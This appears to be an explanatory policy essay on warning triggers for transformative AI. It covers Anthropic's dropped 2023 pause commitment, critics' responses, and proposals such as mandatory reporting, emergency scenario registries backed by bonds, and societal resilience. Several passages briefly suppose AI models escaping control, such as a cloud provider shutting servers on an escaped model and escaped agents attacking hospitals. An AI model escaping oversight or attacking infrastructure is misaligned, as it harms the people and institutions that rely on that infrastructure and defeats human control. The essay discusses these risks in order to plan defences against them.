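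The second may be closer. By August 2026, AI was completing 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If that share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass half in January 2027. If it followed the S-shaped curve common when a new technology replaces an old one, it would have passed half around October 2026. We can't tell which projection is right from the March and August measurements at one company. By another measure, AI's share of approved code, Anthropic was well past half by May.

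Both triggers are suggestions in a research report, and no government has adopted them, so nobody has to act when AI meets either one. Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because it is hard to choose the right threshold in advance, people will dispute what it means when AI crosses it, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI had already passed professional examinations and many supposedly difficult tests without causing a dramatic change in policy.

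That pattern continued after they wrote. In April 2026 they listed ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath as tests on which AI remained well below experts, but by November AI had scored above 90 percent on both. People can easily agree on a trigger that only calls for reassessment, but busy officials can easily ignore it. If the trigger forces a burdensome response, it is harder to ignore, which gives people a strong reason to deny that AI has reached it.

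### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy was the best-known attempt to set a trigger that would require action. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards or, if it couldn't, pause development. For a while the policy worked fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its models wouldn't help novices make chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof that they would. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse for this purpose. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks.

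On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up the promise to pause alone. It had expected its thresholds to lead other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds were so ambiguous that its own staff often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had also been slow to act. One company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

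Karnofsky gives a further reason, which applies to any trigger for burdensome action. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he thought meeting the required security standards could mean pausing for years. The people assessing the models were therefore under pressure to find that the models hadn't crossed a threshold. He also thought that a pause based on unclear evidence would mostly look like a false alarm.

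Critics objected less to the decision than to the earlier promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed Anthropic's honesty but argued that people had relied on its commitments, and that breaking them made future cooperation harder. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. He thought the policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. The old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross first.

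Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. The new policy requires regular public reports on risk, including the risk from some models the company uses only internally. But Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable would attract much less attention if Anthropic released the model anyway. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

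Some conditional promises remain. Under the February policy, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it clearly leads its competitors and can't make a strong case that the model is safe, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks and its own measures don't yet match theirs. This second condition is hard to meet because every competitor must qualify. If four such competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of qualifying, all four would qualify only 41 percent of the time. The promises can also change. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

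Unclear thresholds may discourage cooperation even among people who want it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites experiments in which players had to jointly contribute enough to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they didn't know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. Similarly, an AI company considering a pause doesn't know where the danger begins or whether its rivals will stop there.

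### Which delays other measures could shorten

Several other proposals don't depend on one company holding back alone, and each would help mainly with a different delay.

| Proposal | Main delay it would shorten | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Recognition | People may still disagree about the figures |
| Emergency plans and exercises | Decision | Governments may not fix the faults they find |
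| Shared response capacity | Decision and implementation | Companies may not follow their plans |
| General resilience | Implementation, for many dangers at once | It may not protect against superhuman AI |

Reporting has broad support among researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among international AI researchers, asks governments to set up systems for leading developers to report evidence about their models. Without a reporting rule, each company has reason to stay silent, because its figures could help competitors or attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues add that annual reports would be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. Outsiders learned of the 2026 fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss about nine months after it began. Quarterly reports could have cut that delay to a few months,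 but they couldn't have made people agree on what the fall meant.

Emergency plans can set out who will act, and under what authority, before anyone is frightened. Chan and colleagues want governments to keep plans for mass job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI. They also suggest war games and procedures, agreed with data centre operators, for pausing particular AI research. Barnett and Scher consider it an open question what a good plan would contain, including how officials would learn the right lessons from an emergency.

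An exercise shortens the decision lag only if somebody has the time, money and authority to act on its findings. In 2019 the US government ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic that began in China. It revealed shortages of money and equipment, and confusion about which agencies were in charge. Officials had not fixed these problems when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* proposes a public registry of emergency scenarios to connect the response plans of different organisations. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file the signs that would make them act, the steps they would take and the resources they had set aside. Suppose an AI company's plan for an escaped model relied on a cloud provider shutting down its servers at once, but the provider planned to wait for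 a court order. The registry's staff could spot the conflict, and the two companies could resolve it before an emergency.

Companies might file impressive plans they don't intend to follow. The proposal therefore includes bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met, like the deposits that Tan's model suggests for a race between rivals. Even a modest bond would make a promise more believable than Anthropic's was. But companies value the freedom to decide later, so they probably won't accept bonds unless a government requires them.

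Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Since they expect people and organisations to determine how fast AI's effects spread, they urge governments to reform institutions. People can build resilience without agreeing on whether human-level AI is near, which is a great advantage. A hospital that can restore its records from backups is better protected against criminals, hostile states and escaped AI agents, so the money isn't wasted if no AI agent ever attacks.

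Resilience works best when defenders can move as fast as attackers. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but, as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver each dose of vaccine. More factories and stockpiles would reduce this disadvantage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. If it does lead there, backups and vaccine factories could still limit the damage from early accidents and attacks, but might do little against a system that could find weaknesses faster than people could repair them.
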